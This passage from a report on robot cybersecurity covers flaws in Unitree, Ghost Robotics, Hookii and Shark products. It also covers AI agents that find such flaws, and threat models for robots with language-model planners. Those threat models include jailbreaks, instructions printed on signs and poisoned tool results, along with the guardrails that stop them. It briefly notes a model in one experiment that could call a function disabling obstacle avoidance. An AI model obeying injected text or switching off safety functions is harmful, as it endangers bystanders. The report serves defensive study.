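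The sources also differ on the reward. Laflamme's timeline, as Paganini quotes it, records $5,000 on 6 August, including $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives a total of $6,700. A later payment might explain the difference.

### The Ghost Robotics Vision 60

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. It had some of the same faults as Unitree's much cheaper machines. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes three in version 0.27.2:

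- The link between the robot and its control tablet had no encryption or authentication. An attacker could record genuine traffic, learn its format and send commands from another computer.
- The robot's network ports accepted any device. Someone with a moment beside the robot could plug in a wireless access point and continue from a distance.
- The control app contained encrypted login details that an attacker could recover and use to take full control.

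Behind all three, the robot ran ROS 2 without authentication, so anyone who reached its internal network could read all its data.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reports three more flaws in version 5.5.0 of the app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could join a session without disconnecting or alerting the legitimate operator. An attacker on the local network could also disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. The operator presumably couldn't use the tablet to stop the robot then either.

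INCIBE knew of no fix when it published either advisory. The two advisories describe what an attacker could do but don't mention any attack on a robot in service. An attacker would first have to join the robot's Wi-Fi, which may be a real barrier if the robot is military, as long as the Wi-Fi password isn't in the app.

### How one flaw reaches a fleet

A shared key reduces the time needed to attack many robots. If extracting a key from a robot took a week, an attacker would need about five years to control 267 robots with separate keys, but only a week with a shared key.

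Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined the Neomow, a robot lawnmower made by Hookii. A debugging service on the mower gave root access to anyone on the same network. The mower's files contained a password for Hookii's message server, and every mower used the same password. The server's administrator account still had its default password. The researchers listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

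Giving each robot its own digital certificate is not enough if the server gives that certificate too many permissions. Shark's robot vacuums each had their own certificate for connecting to Amazon's cloud. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 found he could use one vacuum's certificate to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He took control of a second vacuum that he owned. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera feed, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

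During 24 hours in one region, he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers. About 674,000 of them gave a reply linked to the command feature, so the flaw might have reached roughly that many vacuums. He hacked only his own, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

The Shark flaw and Unitree's cloud fault come from leaving out one rule. A server should let an account or device *u* act on a robot *r* only if

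*r* ∈ *O*(*u*)

where *O*(*u*) is the set of robots that *u* has the right to control. Unitree's server didn't apply the rule when it handed out keys, and Shark's didn't apply it when it passed on commands.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Robots within reach | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree set-up, 2025 | The key built into every unit | Any vulnerable model | Bluetooth range |
| Unitree cloud, 2026 | Any Unitree account | Any vulnerable G1 EDU | Bluetooth range |
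| Hookii, 2026 | The password from one mower | 267 connected mowers | Anywhere online |
| Shark, 2026 | The certificate from one vacuum | Vacuums in the same cloud region | Anywhere online |

Unitree also used a hard-coded key in its firmware update files, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). Such a key is hard to replace once it leaks, because every robot already in use depends on it.

A central server can also make flaws faster to fix. SharkNinja, the maker of the vacuums, fixed the permissions on its servers by 20 July 2026, and owners didn't have to install anything. Fixing the flaws in the G1's Bluetooth software requires new firmware on every robot, and some owners will never install it.

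Modern Robotics & A.I. advises households to put smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network. This would make it harder for someone on the main network to reach the robot, and harder for a hacked robot to reach other computers. It would do little against an attack through the maker's servers. The Hookii mower also has its own mobile connection, which bypasses the home network and which owners have no documented way to turn off.

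### AI agents that search for flaws

The Hookii findings come from a test of how well AI can find flaws in robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used CAI, an open-source AI agent for security testing, on three consumer products: the Hookii mower, the HOBOT S7 Pro window-cleaning robot and the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk. They gave CAI only the name of each product. It looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and wrote code to confirm what it found. Human operators guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a company's servers.

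| Product | Flaws found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow mower | 9 | Root access without a login |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | Motor commands accepted from any Bluetooth device |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Movement commands accepted from any Bluetooth device |

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), an account by one of the study's co-authors, lists 16 of the 38 flaws as critical, 14 as high, 6 as medium and 2 as low. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner also accepted new firmware without a digital signature. The exoskeleton verified only a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one.

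The window cleaner poses the most obvious physical risk. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that an attacker within Bluetooth range could turn off the suction while the robot was on a window. The radio chip's data sheet gives that range as up to about 70 metres. They confirmed that the robot obeyed motor commands from a stranger, but they don't report making it fall.

The assessments took about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The team describes its times as approximate and uncontrolled, and most of its members work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. The only direct comparison is with an independent human assessment of the exoskeleton, which reached similar results in about 5 hours. This suggests that skilled people could already find these flaws quickly, and that the larger change is that less skilled people can now find them too.

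Some of the 38 findings are also less certain. The team identified two by reading the exoskeleton's app code and didn't confirm them with a working attack. Another, a leak of a different company's data through the window cleaner's cloud service, appeared only once.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite separate work in which language models reproduced attacks on published flaws for an average of $2.77 each. An assessment like theirs would probably cost more, because finding a new flaw in an unfamiliar robot is harder than reproducing an attack from a public description.

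Most of the flaws were simple. IOActive had found the same kinds in 2017, when its researchers identified nearly 50 flaws across more than a dozen robots. Simple flaws may have survived so long partly because few people knew how to inspect a robot for them. AI agents reduce the need for that expertise, and they can also find subtler faults. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude models, with no hints, found 11 of 21 known logic errors in ordinary software.

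Manufacturers could use the same agents to test a product before they ship it, and an assessment that takes an afternoon costs much less than a recall. But they may not act on the results. The team tried to report its findings to all three companies, and Hypershell replied that it was not accepting security research.

### What the vulnerability counts measure

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It lists published flaws in robots, in drones and in their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

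| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records: attacker can work over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot-specific: attack over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot-specific: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot-specific: possible serious effect on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The 79.1% figure covers all 1,134 records, more than three-quarters of which are not specific to robots. Attackers can exploit 65.5% of the robot-specific flaws without physical contact or a login, which still supports the view that they rarely need to touch the machine. Only 8 of all the records describe flaws that require physical contact with the hardware.

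The 49.8% figure includes only robot flaws with a confirmed fix, so makers may have fixed more. Fixes can be hard to confirm. For UniBLEed, the maker reportedly released a fix, but the researcher has not tested it. The rate for AI software is 90%, but part of the gap may arise because open-source projects publish their fixes, while robot makers often update products without announcing what they fixed.

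Counts of published flaws also depend on who looks for them and how they divide up what they find. UniBLEed involved at least six missing checks and has two CVE numbers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found 38 flaws in three products in about 7 hours, but chose not to request CVE numbers because they doubt that the CVE system leads to repairs. Those 38 would equal 15% of the database's robot-specific records. A maker with many entries may have worse security than its rivals, or it may sell cheap robots that researchers can afford to buy. The number of undiscovered or unpublished flaws is unknown, and the database can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen.

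The security company VicOne helped build the database. Its researchers also organise the Robotic Hacking Village, according to CTFtime, and VicOne LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers its role in assigning CVE numbers to robot flaws. VicOne therefore knows the field well, but it also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these flaws. The safety figure of 31.8% deserves the most caution because it is the group's own judgement of what could happen and is not based on actual attacks.

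### Classification in NIST and MITRE ATLAS

NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning and has no class for a missing password or a shared key. ATLAS covers more of these cases because MITRE adapted some ATLAS techniques from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. *Valid Accounts* covers using real login details, *Unsecured Credentials* finding them in badly protected files, and *Exploit Public-Facing Application* breaking in through a flaw in an internet-facing system.

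| Flaw or action | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Open topic on the Go2 | No class | No close match for the missing check; Command and Scripting Interpreter for the code it runs |
| Bluetooth faults in the G1 | No class | No close match |
| Shared password in Hookii's mowers | No class | Unsecured Credentials; Valid Accounts |
| Excessive permissions on Shark's certificates | No class | Unsecured Credentials; Valid Accounts |
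| Replacing a robot's vision model after a break-in | Model poisoning | Manipulate AI Model |

The borrowed techniques fit the cloud cases fairly well, since a robot maker's server is much like any other company's. They fit local radio and ROS 2 less well, because neither is exposed to the internet. MITRE's separate version of ATT&CK for industrial control systems fits some of these cases better. The general label for software weaknesses is more exact than either taxonomy. The records for the Go2's open topic, the G1's Bluetooth faults and the Vision 60's administration page all list the same weakness, "Missing Authentication for Critical Function".

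The chatbot fault in the G1 lets an attacker upload a file that the AI service saves in the wrong folder, and the fix is to check the file name. The language model plays no part in the attack, so it isn't poisoning or prompt injection, even though the attacker uploads the file to an AI service. If the attacker then used root access to replace the robot's vision model, that step would be an attack on AI in both taxonomies. The maker would have to restore the model and fix the upload service, or the attacker could replace the model again.

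## How a compromise becomes dangerous movement, and what can stop it

A jailbreak, a false signal or a stolen login does physical harm only if it changes what the motors do. Its effects usually pass through several programs before they reach the motors, and each program is a chance to stop the attack.

### Mapping the routes to the motors

In April 2026, Neha Nagaraja, Hayretdin Bahsi and Carlo da Cunha published *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, a threat model for a ground robot with a language-model planner. An edge server, a computer near the robot, collects the user's requests and the robot's sensor data and sends them to a language model in the cloud. The server then turns the model's plan into commands and sends them to the robot.

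The researchers drew the system as a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element:

- processes, such as the program that assembles the prompt
- data stores, such as the memory of the current task
- external entities, such as the user and the cloud model, which the designers don't control
- data flows, the arrows that connect the other three

They then drew two trust boundaries, one around the edge server and one around the robot. Data crosses these boundaries at six main points. At the fourth, some data reaches the server only through the cloud model.

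| Crossing point | What passes | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | Requests, status reports | A jailbreak, or a stolen login |
| Edge server and cloud model | Prompts, plans | A false server that returns the attacker's plan |
| External camera and edge server | Video | A substituted video feed |
| Outside data services and the planning system | Maps, weather, site rules | A false map |
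| Edge server and robot | Commands, sensor data | An old command sent again |
| Robot and surroundings | Movements, sensor readings | False lidar points, or a deceptive sign |

At each crossing, the researchers looked for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. On the wireless link between the edge server and the robot, these could be:

- **Spoofing:** a false access point poses as the edge server. In STRIDE, the term covers any false identity, not only false sensor signals.
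- **Tampering:** an attacker changes the speed in a command.
- **Repudiation:** after a crash, nobody can prove which command the robot received, because neither side keeps tamper-evident logs.
- **Information disclosure:** an eavesdropper learns where the robot is.
- **Denial of service:** jamming cuts the robot off from its server.
- **Elevation of privilege:** the planner uses a skill that the mission doesn't permit.

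The result is a checklist for designers that doesn't show how likely each attack is. The model is analytical, and the researchers based its attack routes on published experiments without testing them on a robot. They also left out poisoned training data and groups of robots, so the model doesn't cover backdoors or a worm that spreads between humanoids.

### Three attack chains

Nagaraja and colleagues followed three attacks from entry point to movement.

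In a direct-command attack, a user types a harmful request. The user interface can check the request's format but not its purpose. The edge server adds a description of the scene and sends everything to the cloud model, which returns an unsafe plan. The server turns the plan into commands, and the robot carries them out. Nothing independently checks the plan before it reaches the robot, so safety depends entirely on the cloud model refusing harmful requests, which jailbreaks are designed to prevent.

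**Text seen by a camera.** An external camera films a printed instruction. A vision program writes a description of the scene, and the instruction enters the prompt as part of that description. The missing check should happen at this step, while the software can still label the words as something the camera saw. Experiments with signs suggest that the cloud model might follow the instruction despite the label.

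**A poisoned tool result.** While writing a plan, the cloud model looks something up in an outside service, where an attacker has written that site policy suspends obstacle avoidance in this area. The model plans accordingly. The lookup happens on the model provider's computers, so the edge server has no record of it, and nobody inspects the result before the model uses it. The robot's owner could add that check by routing all lookups through the edge server.

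An attack can also outlast the original request. If the server saves the poisoned text in its task memory, the text can enter later prompts without further action by the attacker.

All three chains pass through the edge server just before the robot moves, so a good check of the plan there could stop any of them. The check would not stop an attacker who alters commands afterward on the wireless link, or who corrupts the information the check uses by shining a laser at the robot's lidar, so the robot also needs limits of its own.

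### Checking the plan

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a plan checker that uses a second language model. This model never sees the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't reach it directly. It receives a map of the scene, a list of the robot's functions and general rules such as not harming people. From these, it writes specific rules for the current scene:

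*φ* = *φ*₁ ∧ *φ*₂ ∧ … ∧ *φₙ*

Each *φᵢ* is a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and ∧ means "and". If a person is standing in region 2, one rule might be that the robot never goes there. Ordinary software then checks each step of the plan against the rules. RoboGuard sends the plan to the robot if it obeys every rule, and otherwise replaces it with one that does.

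The team proved that the resulting plan always obeys *φ*, whatever the planner proposed. But this guarantee depends on the quality of the rules. In some tests, the second model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon, and most failures came from missing or unsuitable rules.

The table shows how often attacks on a GPT-4o planner succeeded.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
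| Plain harmful request, simulated scenes | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| RoboPAIR, simulated scenes | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full knowledge of RoboGuard, simulated scenes | – | 5.2% |
| RoboPAIR, real Jackal robot | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks in either setting, but ten tasks are too few to measure a low rate of false stops. The real robot faced 35 harmful requests. Even if RoboGuard missed 8% of such attacks, it would stop all 35 about one time in 20.

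The five researchers who created RoboGuard also created RoboPAIR, and they gave RoboGuard three rules that suited the harms in their test. RoboGuard did worse when Wang and colleagues compared guardrails in a test that covered household dangers such as fire and poisoning. In that comparison, attacks caused harm in 24% of cases with RoboGuard and 48% without it.

That study reports that RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of attacks. Intervening in the other 18% could lower the rate of harm by at most 18 percentage points, but the rate fell by 24. This may be because some replaced plans were not counted as interventions.

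Checking the plan isn't necessarily better than checking only the request. With Llama Guard, attacks caused harm in about 20% of cases either way, but it blocked 22% of safe tasks when it checked the plan, compared with 3% when it checked only the request. This may be because plans contain more steps that look suspicious out of context.

Checking each action just before the robot carries it out can prevent more harm. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports that role-play jailbreaks succeeded 5.2% of the time against its method, and Wang and colleagues measured a 4.7% success rate for the same kind of attack. The drawback is RoboSafe's 91% rate of false stops.

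The checks also take time. Wang and colleagues measured the average processing time per safe task:

| Guardrail | Seconds per task |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | Almost 0 |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard (one trained model) | 0.1–0.6 |
| RoboGuard (language model writes rules) | 7.6 |
| MADRA (several language models debate) | 9.7 |
| RoboSafe (language model checks each action) | 22.8 |

A robot can wait 7.6 seconds for a check before setting off, but at 2 metres per second it would travel about 15 metres in that time. Slow checks therefore suit decisions about whether to start a task, and the robot needs a much faster safeguard once it is moving.

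A plan check can also test whether an action is permitted. The signed missions in AuthGuard-R would block a skill that the user never approved, but Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet connected AuthGuard-R to ROS 2 or a simulator.

### Limits on speed, force and place

A plan might not describe how the robot will move. When Yeke and colleagues tested RoboGuard, its translation of requests into robot functions sometimes dropped words such as "violently". A checker given only "put down the cup" can't determine how hard the arm will put it down.

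Limits closer to the motors can control this directly. ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare its 2011 and 2025 editions. The new edition covers several such limits:

- speed monitoring, which checks that the robot stays below a set speed
- power and force limiting, which restricts how hard it can push
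- software limits, which define the space where it may move
- speed and separation monitoring, which makes it slow down or stop as a person approaches

The standard also defines a Class I robot, whose moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, move no faster than 0.25 metres per second and push with no more than 50 newtons. Their kinetic energy is therefore at most ½ × 10 × 0.25² ≈ 0.3 joules, compared with about 6,300 joules for the delivery robot Dot at full speed. A Class I arm could still cut someone if it held a knife, so the tool and the task also need a risk assessment.

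These limits work whatever caused the command, as long as the attacker can't change them. But a speed limit can't stop a slow robot from filming someone or blocking a fire exit.

A **control barrier function** turns a safety requirement into a limit on every command. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. A filter then allows a command only if

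d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*)

where d*h*/d*t* is how fast *h* would change under that command, and *α* is a positive constant. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. When it reaches zero, it may not fall any further. If a command breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. If *d* is its distance from the wall, engineers can set *h* = *d* − 0.5. A robot heading straight for the wall at speed *v* reduces *h* by *v* every second, so the condition becomes

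*v* ≤ *α* × (*d* − 0.5)

With *α* = 1 per second, the robot may travel at 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. Even if a compromised planner keeps commanding full speed, the robot slows down and never comes closer than half a metre. This requires braking of up to 2 metres per second squared, so the filter would fail on a robot with weaker brakes.

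*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) points out that filters of this kind correct only the current action, not the whole plan. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes a related method in which engineers calculate in advance which states are safe, and the software rejects any plan that would take the robot outside them.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

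A robot's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes engage and the distance it covers while braking:

*D* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the braking deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres to stop.

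Suppose the robot begins to stop when its lidar reports an obstacle 1.6 metres ahead, which leaves a margin of 0.2 metres. The table shows what happens if an attacker makes the obstacle look further away or delays the stop command.

| Situation | Distance left when the brakes engage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.2 m | Stops 0.2 m short |
| Distance reading 0.5 m too long | 0.7 m | Hits at 1.1 m/s |
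| Stop command 0.3 s late | 0.6 m | Hits at 1.3 m/s |
| Both | 0.1 m | Hits at 1.9 m/s |
| Stop command never arrives | – | Hits at 2.0 m/s |

A reading 0.2 metres too long, or a delay of 0.1 seconds, would use up the margin. The obstacle in this example also stands still, whereas a person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second would cover another 1.2 metres before the robot stopped.

The designer could increase the margin, but the robot would have to react at 2.5 metres to withstand both attacks in the table. It would then also stop for many people who were never in danger, and might hardly move on a busy pavement.

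Lowering the speed is often a better solution, but every journey then takes twice as long. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs only 0.45 metres to stop. If it still reacted at 1.6 metres, it would stop 0.35 metres short of the obstacle even with both attacks at once.

A stop can't depend on a cloud model. The campus delivery robot received its cloud model's answers 1.5 to 3 seconds late, and at 2 metres per second it would travel 3 to 6 metres in that time.

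### Emergency stops

Pressing a hardware emergency stop button opens an electrical circuit and cuts power to the motors. This doesn't depend on any program, so an attacker who controls the robot's software can't prevent it. A software stop only sends a message, which another program must receive and act on.

The stop button on Yarbo's mowers did not provide this protection, because a remote operator could unlock the mower after someone pressed the button. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds a restart interlock, which should keep a robot still after a stop until someone resets it. If the reset can come over the network, an intruder may be able to send it.

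If anyone can reach a robot's stop function over the network, an attacker can also use it to halt a robot that should keep running. On Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could trigger the emergency stop without a login. An intruder could use this to disable a security robot before a break-in.

A wireless stop needs a rule for what the robot does when it loses the signal. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that a robot with no failsafe may keep repeating its last action when an attacker jams the link. If the robot stops whenever the signal disappears, jamming can no longer keep it moving, but it can stop every robot within range. For a slow delivery robot, stopping is usually the better way to fail.

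A button also works only if somebody is close enough to press it. If a bystander took one second to notice the danger and reach the button, the robot in the example would travel another 2 metres, for a total of 3.4 metres. The button is therefore most useful for stopping an ongoing attack, such as one that sends a mower circling a garden, and will rarely prevent a sudden collision.

### Machines that can't simply stop

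Cutting power makes a wheeled robot roll to a halt or brake, but it makes a multirotor drone fall. A drone falling from 20 metres would hit the ground at about 20 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. A walking robot needs powered joints to balance, so without power a humanoid such as the Unitree G1 could collapse and injure someone. Even an arm bolted to the floor may drop under its own weight. ISO 10218 requires industrial robots to hold their arms in a safe position when power fails.

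Drones and walking robots need a controlled way to end a movement, such as landing, sitting down or kneeling. All of these depend on working sensors and software, which an attacker may already have compromised. In an emergency landing, the drone must also choose where to land, and printed signs changed that choice in the CHAI experiments. A separate flight controller with its own sensors could carry out a simple landing without input from the language model, although the drone might land on someone.

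An attacker who can't take control of a drone may still be able to crash it by making its safety system cut the motors, so a false emergency stop can do as much damage as other attacks. Designers have to make the stop easy for the operator to trigger but hard for anyone else. A button on the drone isn't enough, because the operator can't reach it in flight.

### Safeguards that rely on compromised information

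A safeguard can work as designed and still fail because its information is false. If an attacker made the wall in the earlier example look 0.8 metres further away, the barrier function would let the robot hit it at 0.3 metres per second. The inequality would hold throughout because the robot would be checking it using the false distance.

RoboGuard has a similar weakness. In one real-world test, the team told the Jackal to find and collide with a person. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. It blocked the plan only after the robot had found a person and added them to the map. If lidar flooding or a patch kept the person off the map, RoboGuard would find no rule violation to block. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that protecting it requires separate safeguards for perception.

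| Safeguard | What it relies on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan checker | Map of the scene; suitable rules | A person missing from the map; commands sent straight to the motors |
| Speed limit | Wheel or joint sensors; a stored setting | An intruder who changes the setting |
| Protected zone | The robot's estimated position | Satellite or lidar spoofing |
| Barrier function | Measured distances; known braking ability | A false distance |
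| Hardware emergency stop | A person within reach | An attack too quick for the person to react |

The speed limit is probably the hardest software safeguard to defeat from outside, because it relies on wheel sensors that measure rotation directly and are unaffected by a laser or a printed sign. A separate bumper or short-range sensor wired to the brakes can also detect an obstacle that the main lidar misses, although a fast robot would already be too close to avoid hitting it.

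An intruder with full access to the main computer could switch off any safeguard that runs there. In the Go2 experiments, the language model itself could call a function that disabled obstacle avoidance. Moving safety limits to a separate chip helps only if the main computer can't rewrite the chip's settings. ISO 10218 has rules for verifying safety settings, for example with checksums, but an attacker who can change a setting may also be able to calculate the matching checksum. A digital signature would be harder to forge.

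None of the guardrail studies above tested a hardware stop or a separate speed limiter during an attack, so there is no measured rate to compare with RoboGuard's 2.3% or RoboSafe's 5.2%. The case for these safeguards rests on physics and on their independence from the compromised software.

### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not mention cybersecurity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the first part of the 2025 edition, which covers the robot itself, requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats. If the assessment finds that a threat could affect safety, the manufacturer must secure the robot's communication interfaces, authenticate its users and encrypt its communications.

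The instruction handbook must also describe how the robot prevents unauthorised access and what the owner needs to do. The second part of the standard covers complete robot installations, and IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) lists a new cybersecurity clause in that part too.

Separate rules for safety messages cover corruption, delay and false messages that a receiver mistakes for real ones. Delay matters in the stopping example, where a tenth of a second removed the whole margin. A robot could guard against this by stopping automatically when a regular safety message arrives late.

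The standard gives few details of its own on how to assess cyber threats. *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by a member of the committee that wrote the standard, explains that the standard refers to IEC TS 63074, which in turn refers to the industrial security standard IEC 62443. The committee member would have preferred more emphasis on IEC 62443. More guidance is coming in ISO's *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems* (2026), which is still a draft.

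The standard's reliability targets also provide little information about attacks. One target that the article discusses allows a safety function 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, or about one every 258 years of continuous use, but this figure counts only faults that occur by chance.

Authentication would have helped against several of the flaws in Unitree's and Hookii's robots, but not against a printed sign or a poisoned training example, because either can reach the model without anyone logging in.

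Most of the robots in these cases also fall outside the standard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* excludes consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, military and police robots, and anything that flies. It covers an arm mounted on a mobile platform in a factory, but not the hazards of the platform driving around. A manufacturer of delivery robots or home humanoids could follow its cybersecurity clauses voluntarily.

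## Where the two taxonomies fit robots and where they do not

NIST and MITRE wrote their classifications for AI systems in general, so some attacks on robots match an entry closely and others match none. In the table, a direct fit means the attack meets the wording of the entry. A stretched fit means the match needs an extra assumption or conflicts with the entry's labels or examples.

| Attack family | NIST class | Fit | ATLAS techniques | Fit |
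|---|---|---|---|---|
| False objects in lidar, radar or ultrasonic data | Evasion, if a learned model misreads the data | Stretched | Physical Environment Access; Evade AI Model | Stretched |
| Lidar flooding, jamming and camera blinding | Availability violation; evasion by effect | Stretched | Physical Environment Access; Denial of AI Service | Stretched |
| Spoofing that shifts a robot's estimated position | No clear class | None | Physical Environment Access, if a learned model uses the position | Stretched |
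| Sound that makes a camera tracker switch target | Evasion | Direct | Physical Environment Access; Evade AI Model | Direct |
| Stickers and patches that mislead sign readers and driving programs | Evasion | Direct | Craft Adversarial Data; Physical Environment Access; Evade AI Model | Direct |
| Patches and altered images against VLAs | Evasion | Stretched | Craft Adversarial Data; Physical Environment Access; Evade AI Model | Stretched |
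| Jailbreaks of language-model planners | Misuse, by direct prompting | Direct | Direct prompt injection; LLM Jailbreak | Direct |
| Harmless-sounding commands with dangerous results | Misuse, if the command gets around a restriction | Stretched | Direct prompt injection | Stretched |
| Instructions on signs, in calendar entries or in tool results | Indirect prompt injection | Direct | Indirect prompt injection; Physical Environment Access for signs | Direct |
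| False statements on signs and objects | Between evasion and indirect prompt injection | Stretched | Physical Environment Access; Evade AI Model | Stretched |
| Poisoned demonstrations and tampered models | Backdoor poisoning; model poisoning | Direct | Training Data Poisoning; Manipulate AI Model; AI Supply Chain Compromise | Direct |
| Open middleware topics and Bluetooth flaws | No class | None | No close match | None |
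| Shared passwords and excessive cloud permissions | No class | None | Unsecured Credentials; Valid Accounts | Direct |

NIST's taxonomy directly fits five of these 13 attack families, and ATLAS fits six. Grouping the attacks differently would change the totals but probably not the pattern. Both taxonomies fit well when an attacker gives a learned model a misleading input or tampers with its training. They fit less well when a false signal reaches a sensor, and NIST's doesn't cover attacks that involve no learned model.

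Some of the gaps follow from NIST's purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. A missing password falls outside that definition. A robot maker who used the taxonomy as a complete checklist would miss the flaws that gave researchers root access to the Unitree Go2 and G1.

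Jamming also fits NIST's taxonomy poorly, though less obviously. NIST has a class for availability violations, and a robot with a jammed receiver has lost a service. But for predictive AI, such as a program that labels images, that class contains only three kinds of poisoning and one kind of attack that wastes a model's energy or time. None of these covers using a radio transmitter to jam a robot's receiver.

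### Models that are both predictive and generative

Both catalogues separate predictive AI from generative AI, such as a chatbot. NIST lists evasion only under predictive AI. Similarly, MITRE labels Craft Adversarial Data, its five sub-techniques and Evade AI Model only as "Predictive AI".

A VLA such as OpenVLA fits both the generative and predictive categories. It is generative because it picks movements as a chatbot picks words, but attackers design patches against it much as they would against a model that reads signs. MITRE defines adversarial data as inputs modified to cause the effect an attacker wants. A patch against a VLA meets that definition and is excluded only because the VLA is labeled generative.

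An engineer who filtered ATLAS by label for threats to generative and agentic AI would find prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning, but not the patches that made VLAs fail their tasks. The results would include Physical Environment Access, which carries all three AI labels, but that entry covers only how the attacker reaches the model.

Six of ATLAS's defences also have "Predictive AI" in their names. One is to use independent sensors of different kinds, such as radar, lidar and depth sensors. A robot needs that protection whichever kind of model processes its sensor data.

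An analyst could work around the split by treating a VLA as predictive when the attacker changes pixels and as generative when the attacker writes words. This fails when an attack has features of both. Liu and colleagues describe TRAP, which uses a physical patch to hijack the step-by-step reasoning a VLA produces before it moves. The method is evasion, but it targets reasoning that a sign reader doesn't have.

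MITRE could fix most of this by adding two labels to a few entries. NIST would have to list evasion under generative AI as well.

### No entry for bodily injury

Suppose an attacker misleads a delivery robot and it knocks down a pedestrian. ATLAS has a technique called External Harms, for damage outside the attacked system, and its sub-techniques can be tested against this case:

| Sub-technique | What it covers | Does the injury fit? |
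|---|---|---|
| Financial Harm | Losses through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay | No |
| Reputational Harm | Loss of public trust in an organisation | Only as a later consequence |
| Societal Harm | Harm to the public or to vulnerable groups, such as children who see vulgar content | Loosely |
| User Harm | Various harms to individual victims, including financial and reputational ones | Best, although the pedestrian isn't a user |
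| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Stolen models and data | No |

None of the five mentions bodily injury. Damage to objects is almost as hard to place. Financial Harm includes property only when someone loses it through crimes such as theft and fraud, so a shop window that the robot breaks doesn't fit.

An analyst can still file the collision under External Harms without choosing a sub-technique. A broken leg would then have the same code as any other unlisted harm, so nobody could use ATLAS codes to count injuries.

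Analysts may not use the External Harms entry at all, judging by *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, the threat model from April 2026. It makes safety a main objective alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability, and names External Harms as a typical ATLAS technique. All three of its attack chains end in unsafe movement, but it doesn't classify any of them as External Harms when it describes them.

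None of NIST's groups of attacks has an entry for physical harm either. Danger to people appears instead in Vassilev and colleagues' examples, such as cars that swerved into oncoming lanes and generative models whose tools have real-world consequences.

NIST's index lists "compromising connected resources" as a privacy compromise, which makes sense when the resource is a mailbox or a database. A robot's planner may be connected to an arm, so the same kind of attack could have physical effects.

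A list of attacks can reasonably leave out injury, because the harm depends on the machine and the place as much as on the method. A patch that stops a car may be a nuisance in a car park and lethal on a motorway. Vassilev and colleagues include the severity of the outcome in their definition of risk, but they don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. Liu and colleagues likewise treat physical safety as a possible aim of the attacker and record it separately from the point of entry.

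This argument is weaker for ATLAS, which already lists several outcomes as separate entries. It has a numbered entry for financial loss, so it could also have one for physical injuries such as a crushed hand.

### Defences written for software

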